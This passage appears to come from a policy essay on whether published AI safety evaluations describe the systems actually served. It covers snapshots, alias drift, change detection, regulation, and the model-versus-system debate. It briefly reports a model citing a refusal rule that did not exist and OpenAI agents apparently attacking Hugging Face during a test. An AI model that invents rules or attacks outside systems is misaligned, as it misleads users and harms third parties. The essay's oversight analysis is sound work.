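| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a pinned, callable snapshot | 1 of 9 |
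| A way to confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |

Most of these developers publish serious safety results but don't connect those results to the systems they serve. The scores cover only what outsiders can see, so a company that scores zero may still keep excellent internal records.

Anthropic is the one developer that names a tested snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. Anthropic ran the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final snapshot, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards, so those figures don't describe the released model.

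Published evaluations are hardest to match to chat apps. Of the seven developers that run both an API and a chat app, none discloses which dated model snapshot its app uses, and only Mistral includes changes to its chat app in its developer changelog.

The paper has two small inconsistencies that don't affect its main result. It gives the number of developers that document behavior changes in existing models as four of nine in words, but as three of nine in the score beside them. It also lists `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an alias, although Anthropic defines it as a snapshot.

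*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports an audit of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 had a full chain of custody in its public documentation. The audit also checked whether companies clearly explain when a change in behavior leads them to repeat their evaluations or narrow their earlier safety claims. Its question, vocabulary and reliance on public documents are so close to Abraham and Bucknall's that it is safer to treat the two audits as one body of evidence than as independent confirmation.

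### How a name comes to mean something else

GPT-5 shows that a published evaluation can be hard to match to the system in use even when a company publishes a lot. An auditor who calls the API can request the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI's system card gives safety scores for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking but doesn't specify which dated snapshot either label refers to. The snapshot's date is GPT-5's release date, so the auditor could reasonably guess that it is one of the models in the card. Even if the guess were right, the auditor wouldn't know whether the prompt and filters were the same. OpenAI's usage policies wouldn't help, because they apply to the whole service.

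DeepSeek has offered a model under the API name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024, but the model behind that name has changed. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under it over nineteen months. A safety test of `deepseek-chat` from the first month would have described a different model from the one in use under that name by the end.

DeepSeek recorded the releases in its public notes, so this *alias drift* was not strictly a silent update. A silent update is a change that affects behavior and that the company doesn't publicly disclose. But a hospital whose software has called `deepseek-chat` every day since 2024 may still not know that the model behind that name has changed if nobody there reads the release notes.

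Even a model name with a specific version number can be redirected to a different model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) points out that on October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a change it documented in its changelog. Google had released the older model less than two months earlier.

Companies also retire snapshots, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the original test. Facchini read the policies and contracts of six companies and found that none promised a year's notice. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models, but it gave three for a GPT-4.1 snapshot that it plans to shut down in January 2027. Mistral also gave three months instead of six for one of its models. The companies can edit the documentation that contains these promises, and none of the contracts guaranteed that a particular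 model would stay stable.

### A pinned snapshot, one year later

In September 2025, Facchini had the GPT-4.1 snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` play an investor and decide how much money to put into a startup. Only the founder's name and university varied between pitches. A year later, Facchini sent the same prompts to the same snapshot, with 5,400 requests each time.

Founders from elite universities got more money in both years, but the advantage shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A joint test of nine such effects of name and university found a change in the overall pattern that would occur by chance about one time in 200. Repeating the second run five weeks later gave nearly the same results, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't seem to explain the change.

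The evidence has weaknesses. The study's stricter test, which treats the 36 founder names as the units of comparison, showed no clear change in any single effect. The 2025 run didn't record which model the server reported using, and Facchini settled on the hypothesis after collecting the data. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter an unchanged model's output. Such a change could be the cause, but the outputs aren't enough to confirm it.

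Claude Fable 5.1 seemed to change faster. Its preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, while the API reported the same model name. Facchini repeated the measurement only once and so could not tell a lasting change from noise.

These results are about bias, which is closer to alignment than the coding faults in Anthropic's postmortems. They also show the danger of assuming that an old result still applies to a successor. Among founders who received funding, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave elite founders about €30,000 more than others, and its 2026 successor gave them about €9,000 more. But the gap between the funding rates of elite and other founders grew from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor who rechecked only the funding amounts would conclude that the bias had fallen by two-thirds.

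*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML paper, argues more generally against applying earlier safety results to an updated model. It presents a proof that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably determine whether the model will stay aligned after an update.

### One model name on several hosts

The same model name can also refer to different systems at the same time. Azure applies content filters by default, for example, so a refusal rate measured for GPT-5 on Azure may not hold on OpenAI's own API.

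Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision of each model. It lists gpt-oss-120b at MXFP4, a compressed 4-bit format. Customers of the other six can't tell from public documents whether their host uses the same format as the developer's tests.

A model's retirement date can also differ between the developer's own API and a cloud platform. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another eleven months. During those periods, customers could still use the models on Bedrock, but a researcher whose only account was with the developer could no longer check their behavior.

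*The name is not the model*, a forum post, describes two routes to what was reportedly the same version of Google's Gemini that refused requests differently. About one in ten refusals on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule, although the logged system prompt contained no such rule. Either the model invented the rule or some hidden software added it, and the caller could not tell which.

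### How outsiders detect a change

Since companies don't have to announce every change, researchers have looked for ways to detect changes that take few resources. The basic method is to send the same prompts at different times and test statistically whether the answers differ by more than chance. An early version, *You've Changed* (2025), compares linguistic features of the generated text. It also discusses the problem that the model may change while the researcher is still collecting the sample, which mixes old and new answers.

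Newer methods need only the first token of each answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends the letter "x", reads the probabilities the server returns for the first token, and compares their averages over time. The test works only if the server returns these probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by looking for prompts on which the model is almost perfectly undecided between two first tokens. If *g* is the gap between the two tokens' raw scores and *T* is the temperature, the probability of the first one is

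*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)).

When two tokens have equal logits, each comes up half the time. If a small change to the model then raises one logit 0.05 above the other, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to about 51%, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to over 99%.

The researchers send each candidate prompt three times at the lowest temperature and keep those that don't always get the same answer. They sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. Each later check takes only three requests for each of five prompts. If all five prompts are evenly split between two tokens, the chance that every prompt gives the same token on all three of its requests is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. If a change made each prompt always return a single token, that result would occur every time. Real prompts rarely behave this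 neatly, but the example shows why 15 very short requests can be enough to detect a change.

The next table compares the methods' accuracy at detecting deliberate changes to open models. Accuracy is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second row comes from Chauvin and colleagues, and the other rows come from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which used a slightly different set of models and changes.

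| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Nearly tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token answers | 0.67 | $146 |

Even an accurate test needs a strict threshold when it runs every hour. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, hourly checks would produce about 88 false alarms a year for each endpoint (one model at one host). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* therefore raised an alarm only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The study monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The shift in GPT-4.1 may have come after this monitoring ended or been too small to pass the threshold.

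Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The change at one of them matched an entry in Together AI's changelog. On January 29, 2026, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

Most of the other changes are unconfirmed. The probability test researchers asked four companies about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

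### Why an alarm doesn't identify the layer

These tests compare P(*y* | *x*; *w*, *c*) at two times. A difference shows that *w* or *c* changed, but it doesn't identify the change, because new weights, a new system prompt, lower precision and different chips can all shift the same probabilities.

A more serious limitation for safety is that these methods can detect very small changes in the weights but almost none in software that acts only on dangerous requests. The letter "x" will not trigger a biology classifier, and a router will probably send it to the same model every time. If a company turned off its biology classifier, a monitor that sends only "x" could run for years without detecting the change.

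To notice changes in safeguards, a tester has to send prompts that the safeguards are meant to catch. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a public system that tracks refusals over time on more than 400 social issues. It covers OpenAI's moderation service, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, and DeepSeek in English and Chinese. These issues are a useful start, but a refusal to discuss Taiwan and a refusal to help with a pathogen may depend on entirely different software.

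Running both kinds of test would help narrow down the cause of a change. If refusals change while the probabilities for neutral prompts stay the same, a classifier or router is a more likely cause than new weights. If a model changes at only one host, the host is the most likely cause. But both tests could still miss a hidden safeguard like the one Fable 5 launched with, which weakened certain answers without refusing.

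The ICML audit included four small experiments on such problems. They covered answers that steer the user away from a harmful request without refusing it, differences among endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and answers to prompts repeated over 30 days at settings meant to give the same answer each time. Behavior varied in all four. The paper doesn't attribute the variation to any particular mechanism, because no public information linked the deployed systems to a known artifact.

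Security researchers have rarely studied this question. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, found almost no research on the threat of a "dishonest service".

### Hashes and configuration identifiers

A *content hash* is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash during a test and request the same version later. This shows that matching an evaluation to a specific deployment is technically possible, though Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company they examined.

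A hash still requires trust in the host, because a dishonest host could report the right hash and run something else. A stricter method is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a server prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. But zkLLM, one such system, needs several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too long for a chat. For ordinary customers, a hash combined with occasional statistical tests is more practical.

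A hash of the weights also leaves out the rest of the system. Facchini proposes that every response carry a version record with the requested model name, the model that answered and a fingerprint. A developer could add separate identifiers for the system prompt, classifiers, routing rules and server software, and print the same identifiers in its safety report. A reader who saw that only the classifier identifier had changed would have more reason to doubt the misuse results than the honesty results.

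Such identifiers would also let outsiders estimate π(*c*), the share of requests that run under each configuration. If an evaluator opened 300 separate sessions and every one showed the tested configuration, they could be 95% confident that at least 99% of similar sessions use it.

Publishing classifier rules and thresholds would help attackers, so companies have a legitimate reason to keep them secret. They can still publish an identifier made by hashing their settings together with a secret random string, which lets outsiders see whether the settings have changed without learning what they are. Attackers would also learn when to start probing again, but this seems a small risk compared with publishing the rules.

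Frequent changes to the system are a harder problem. An identifier that covered everything, down to the batch size, would change constantly and almost never match a published evaluation. One that covered only the prompt and the classifiers would change less often, but it would not have reflected the server faults of August 2025.

A hash also can't show whether a change matters, since correcting a typo changes it just as much as deleting a rule about self-harm. Someone has to decide which changes call for a new test, and Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for that decision. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* suggests a lighter measure for research papers, which would include a machine-readable record of what was used and a few small tests with known results, such as whether the model still refuses a certain request. If a test later fails, the paper's results may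 no longer apply. Passing the tests would be weaker evidence that the results still apply, because a few tests can easily miss a change.

### Permission to test

Outside testing also needs the company's permission, or at least its tolerance. Abraham and Bucknall judged that the terms of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms prohibit it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which they could apply to benchmarking.

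Counting those five is a rather strict reading, since a university audit of bias is not a competing product. Facchini sent 248,400 requests to models from five developers through ordinary paid access. Still, a clause can discourage testing even if no one enforces it. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

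Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors. Testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. A company that knows which account is running the tests could give that account the evaluated configuration and other customers a different one, so testers should be allowed to give notice after they have collected their results.

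## What laws and company frameworks say about configuration changes

Regulators can require developers to hand over records that outside testers can only request. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information about general-purpose AI models, evaluate them itself, order a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How far these powers apply to a rewritten system prompt or a looser classifier depends on how the law distinguishes models from systems.

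### Models and systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models and companies that supply AI systems. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that builds its own model into its own product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has both sets of duties.

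The table lists the main duties. The dates for systems come from Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of this year's amendments.

| What a company supplies | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on it, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | Since August 2025 (August 2027 for models already on the market then) |
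| General-purpose model with *systemic risk*, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Also evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | As above |
| System that talks with people | Telling them that it is an AI | Since August 2026 |
| System that could make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent | Reasonable measures to prevent this | Since December 2, 2026 |
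| High-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants | Risk management, human oversight and a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements | From December 2027 (August 2028 for safety parts of regulated products) |

The strictest rules for systems are therefore still a year or more away, but the December 2 ban already makes one part of the configuration a legal matter. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the ban covers general-purpose image, video and audio generators as well as purpose-built "nudifier" apps, and suitable safeguards include classifiers on inputs and outputs. If a company switched off those classifiers, a lawful image generator could become prohibited without any change to its weights.

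The European Commission has only just begun to enforce the model rules. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails.

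### A compute test that a new prompt can't trigger

Companies often modify models that somebody else trained. The Commission had to decide when such a company takes on a model provider's duties, and it chose a test based on training compute, the number of operations used in training. If the original model took *C* operations to train and the modification takes *M*, the company normally becomes the provider of the modified model when

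*M* > *C*/3.

If the model has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate *C*, the company uses a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, as the threshold.

A company that writes a new system prompt trains nothing, so *M* = 0 however much the model's behavior changes. Raising the reasoning effort uses more computing power when the model runs, but none in training. A new classifier does need training, but it is a separate model, and its training would add very little even if it counted. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a classifier with a billion parameters on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one 550,000th of the threshold.

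The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the test's high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. The Commission didn't design the test to find risky changes. Its actual concern is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the threshold is only an indication of that. In principle, it could find such a change below the threshold.

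The test doesn't apply to the original developer. Under the guidelines, everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, so OpenAI can't create a legally new model by editing ChatGPT's prompt. It must still keep its risk assessment up to date after release, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is continuous.

Abraham and Bucknall describe the compute threshold as a test for substantial modification under Article 25 of the Act, which concerns high-risk systems. Under that article, a prompt can change a company's legal role. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical company that licenses a general chatbot and writes a prompt template that makes it rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given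 the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

A *substantial modification* to a system that is already high-risk is a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. CERRE proposes that official guidance include a list of changes that may matter, including system prompts that unlock new capabilities, reconfigured filters and changed safety thresholds. In one of its examples, a personnel department uses the settings menu to lower the cutoff for a shortlist, which may alter the risks to applicants without any new code or training.

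This approach is harder to use for ordinary chat apps. As CERRE points out, they generally have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare a change against.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

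The chapter formally covers models, not systems, but signatories agree to consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs. They also accept a broad definition of "model" that treats versions with different tools or safeguards as the same model. Under that definition, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, and a signatory in Anthropic's position has to explain how the safeguards and risks of the two versions differ.

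Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a *Model Report*. Much of it concerns configuration:

- The report includes the system prompt. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief, reads this as the prompts of all the company's own systems that use the model, and suggests comparing them with prompts that outsiders have extracted.
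- The company describes every safety measure and its limitations, and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities.
- It explains how it ran its evaluations, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one.
- It states the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

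A complete report could give the AI Office the record of prompts and safeguards required for a chain of custody. Customers and researchers wouldn't get the same record, because the company only has to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules and, in most cases, not to delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These promises provide part of the legal protection that Abraham and Bucknall want. But the company selects the evaluators, and it promises them access to the most capable version on the market and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. A university team with an ordinary paid account may get neither the access nor the protection.

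A signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Examples include new tools, more computing power at the time of use, and changes in how systems integrate the model. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

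If a company's case relies on a classifier that catches 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, the company would almost certainly have to update the case before moving the threshold so that the classifier catches only 80%. It would not have to update the case before adding a prompt line that limits the length of answers. For changes between these extremes, the company decides what is material, unless the AI Office disagrees.

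Whether a change requires a new report also depends on which risk it affects. Every signatory must assess four risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider other possible systemic risks, including those to public mental health, but they have more discretion there. So Anthropic might be able to delete the self-harm instructions from the claude.ai prompt without a new report, even though Fable 5 did far worse in conversations about self-harm without that prompt.

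### California's transparency law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and other material modifications, so further training can move a model past that threshold, but changing its system prompt does not add to the total.

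California law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define the phrase, but a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in a published safety framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. A company could therefore count changes to prompts, classifiers and tools, or it could count only new weights.

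Large developers have to describe their safeguards, but only in general terms. A developer's framework describes how the developer applies measures against catastrophic risk, reviews their adequacy before a release, and uses outside parties to assess them. The transparency report for each model summarizes the risk assessments. Neither document has to include the system prompt, the classifier thresholds or the routing rules.

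The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. If a company said publicly that it relied on a classifier and then knowingly removed it, repeating that statement could break the law. A company that didn't know the classifier was off would have a better defense, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so most chat app failures fall well outside it.

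### Company frameworks

The largest developers had written safety frameworks before California required them. The table compares the versions listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which were current in November 2025.

| Framework | What the thresholds measure | Role of safeguards | What calls for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | The model's dangerous capabilities | Stronger security and misuse protections once a model reaches a threshold | A large gain in capability, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better methods of drawing out capabilities |
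| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | The model's dangerous capabilities | Must reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release | A new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain, or new deployment conditions that make the old reports inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Capabilities that would be dangerous without safeguards | Must support a written argument that the risk is acceptable before public release | Meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance |

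In all three, the thresholds apply to the model alone, while the release decision also depends on its safeguards. This division is sensible because a company needs to know how dangerous a model could be before it can choose the protection. But it leaves a gap after release, because an engineer can loosen a classifier without changing the model's capabilities, and a rule based only on capability gains wouldn't require a new assessment.

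OpenAI's framework addresses configuration changes most directly, because it covers significant changes in deployment conditions. Its examples are large changes, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights, so moving a threshold might not qualify. The other two companies relied more on monitoring after release. Anthropic's policy required it to watch for failures in its safeguards and fix them quickly, and Google DeepMind could revise its safety argument based on what it learned.

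In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy, which relies on regular risk reports that cover capabilities and safeguards together. Under this version, Anthropic raised its risk rating because classifiers were missing from its contractor platforms, although no model had become more capable.

### Three triggers for disclosure and testing

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

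| Trigger | When it applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability shift | A benchmark score moves past a set threshold, refusals on a fixed safety test change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Carry out a full new evaluation |
| Behavioral drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component change | The company changes a system prompt, classifier, router, retrieval system, tool, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

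They leave the exact thresholds open. To see how the triggers would work, suppose we use two invented rules: a change of 5 percentage points on a capability benchmark or safety test requires a new evaluation, and any statistically significant change in answers to ordinary prompts counts as drift. The third case below shows a flaw in the first rule.

In April 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's prompt to limit it to 25 words between tool calls. This would have required a log entry as a component change, and it would almost certainly have counted as drift because its purpose was to shorten answers. The 3% drop that Anthropic later found on one evaluation would not have required a full new evaluation.

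Deleting the self-harm instructions from a chat app's prompt could have the opposite pattern, barely changing answers to ordinary questions but moving the safety test score by far more than 5 points. The test has to be large enough to detect a change, though. By the formula used earlier for server faults, detecting a fall in the share of appropriate conversations from 96% to 91% with the usual 80% power takes about 380 conversations per version, far more than Anthropic seems to have run for Fable 5.

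In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium. This changed the reasoning budget, so a log entry would have been due. The answers probably drifted as well. Whether a full evaluation was due would depend on how far the scores fell, and Anthropic described the loss as slight on most tasks.

A full test for dangerous capabilities would have been wasteful in any case, because users could still choose high effort and the most the model could do had not changed. The model's safety at medium effort, the level most people would now get, did need checking. Appendix 3.2 of the EU code supports that kind of check. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluations under the appendix must match the model's expected use, including the computing power it gets while answering. If a company introduces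 an effort level higher than any it has tested, it does need to repeat the dangerous-capability tests.

In the earlier example, a classifier flags 1% of harmless requests and catches 99% of harmful ones. The company raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, and the classifier then flags 0.1% of harmless requests and catches 94.1% of harmful ones. The company has to log the change. A drift test might miss it, because only about nine in every 1,000 harmless prompts get different treatment.

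The safety score falls by 4.9 points, just under the threshold for a new evaluation, but the share of harmful requests that get through rises nearly sixfold, from 1% to 5.9%. A fixed number of points is therefore a poor measure for a safeguard that works almost all the time. A rule based on the relative increase in the failure rate would catch this change, and about 210 harmful test prompts per version would be enough to detect it.

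| Change | EU compute test | Log entry | Updated documentation | Full new evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-word limit added to the prompt | No | Yes | Almost certainly | No |
| Self-harm instructions deleted | No | Yes | Perhaps not | Probably |
| Default effort lowered to medium | No | Yes | Probably | Depends on the loss |
| Classifier threshold raised | No | Yes | Perhaps not | Narrowly not, unless the rule uses failure rates |

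### Whether the reporting is worth the effort

Suppose, for illustration, that a company makes 200 configuration changes a year. If each log entry takes half an hour, the log takes 100 hours a year, which a large developer would hardly notice. If a full evaluation takes 20 person-weeks, repeating it after every change would take 4,000 person-weeks, or more than 80 people working all year. If only five changes reach the threshold for a full evaluation, the work falls to 100 person-weeks, or about two people working all year. In practice, OpenAI made four rounds of changes to GPT-5.2's settings in 26 days, so a rule that required full testing every time would either stop such changes or lead companies to run superficial tests.

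The log has the most benefit relative to its burden. When Claude Code seemed to get worse in spring 2026, a log would have let users look up what had changed and when. An outside auditor who found a shift in a pinned model could have checked whether the shift coincided with a new prompt or a server change. The public log doesn't need to include every detail. The company could disclose publicly that it adjusted a biology classifier and tell only the regulator in which direction and by how much.

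Full evaluations are harder to justify when a change is meant to reduce harm. In April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night to make GPT-4o less sycophantic. If every edit that caused a large change in a safety test result had to wait for a full evaluation, users would have had the more sycophantic version for longer. The EU code largely avoids this delay, because a change that reduces risk doesn't normally undermine the case for accepting the risk. Abraham and Bucknall's capability trigger could apply to changes in either direction, so it would need an exception that lets companies make urgent fixes first and test them afterward.

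Companies might also learn to keep their scores steady on the fixed tests while behavior changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest rotating the tests or giving secret ones to qualified outsiders, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Some of the worst configuration faults would escape all three triggers unless companies also tested on a schedule. xAI apparently didn't know that it had activated old instructions for Grok in July 2025, so it could not have logged them. A prompt drift test might have caught the result, though. The classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms had been off from the start, so there was no change to set off a trigger.

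## Should safety claims cover the model or the whole system?

A rule about when to retest presupposes a claim that the test supports. Researchers disagree about whether that claim should describe the weights or everything a user encounters. The argument for the whole system has three premises:

1. Harm comes from what deployed systems do.
2. What a system does depends on its configuration as well as its weights.
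3. Companies can change the configuration without retraining the model.

The conclusion is that a claim about the weights alone doesn't settle whether a deployment is safe.

The argument fails if the configuration matters too little to make a safe deployment unsafe. Let *h* be the highest acceptable share of harmful answers, and suppose that no permitted configuration raises the share by more than *d* above its value in the test. If H(*w*, *c*₀) is at most *h* − *d*, the model is safe under every permitted configuration, and the others don't need testing. For Claude Fable 5, removing the claude.ai prompt raised the share of bad answers to single messages about self-harm by about 0.6 percentage points. In long conversations about self-harm, it raised the share of failed conversations by 38 points. A safety claim about the weights could allow for a 0.6-point increase, but hardly for a 38-point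 one.

### Two essays from 2024

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) defends a strong form of the whole-system view. It argues that, with a few exceptions, a safety question doesn't make sense until someone specifies where and how people will use the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, so they would rather rely on email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

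They made exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the image consented. They limited the argument mainly to misuse, and thought it applied less strongly to bias, accidents and reward hacking. Many of the alignment failures described so far, such as flattery or a bad response to someone in crisis, involved no misuse, so whole-system claims about them need to rest on measurements, like the ones with and without the claude.ai prompt.

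In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

The two essays are partly about different questions. O'Keefe's reply is about where to put a safeguard, while Narayanan and Kapoor also ask what anyone can conclude from studying a model. A company could train a chatbot not to flatter people, which is a fix to the weights, but it would still have to test the finished product to find out whether it flatters them.

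Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote more favorably about work on models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they said they were "not against model alignment" and credited it with reducing harmful and biased outputs, but they still argued that the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model. They conceded that a model could judge a user's intent better with more information about the user, but said that providing it would create new privacy and security risks.

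The phishing example is somewhat weaker for agents, because an agent that finds the targets, writes the emails and builds the web page sees most of the scheme. An attacker can still keep the overall plan in separate software and give the model one innocent-looking piece at a time, but that takes more work.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) goes further than either essay. It starts from the engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that safety belongs to a whole system and never to one component. Singhal argues that company safety frameworks make a model *secure*, meaning that it stays inside its owner's limits, whereas a system is *safe* only if society tolerates the remaining risk. The system includes the people who deploy and use it. This raises a good question about who should choose *h*, which we can't answer by measuring H. Tests of the model are still needed, though, and Singhal accepts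 that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real risk.

### Models outside their intended deployment

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights, or steals unpublished ones, can run the model without the developer's classifiers. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that defenses fail for open models if they assume bad actors can't get the weights. The problem may soon become more serious, since the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026).

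A thief who steals a model's weights also deploys a system, with a configuration *c* of the thief's choosing, so theft is consistent with the premise that harm comes from deployed systems. But a developer can make a true claim about its own product and still leave out most of the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals the weights, and that the stolen model would do 1,000 times as much damage as the guarded product does in a year. Theft then adds 20 times the product's own expected damage. To cover that risk, the developer needs a claim about what the weights can do in the worst configuration anyone could build, and another about how well it protects the weights.

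Harm can also happen before release. In a July 2026 post, the programmer antirez predicted that the first serious AI incident would very likely happen inside a frontier lab during testing. The post referred to OpenAI's agents, which had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test that month, in a configuration no customer ever used. Internal use and testing should therefore count as deployments, each with its own safety claim. These claims may need to be stricter than those for released systems, since testers often remove safeguards on purpose.

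### Tendencies that persist across configurations

Another objection is that a model's character stays mostly the same when its deployment changes. The large scaffolding study offers some evidence for this. Two of its three scaffolds had average effects within 2 percentage points, a margin Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter.

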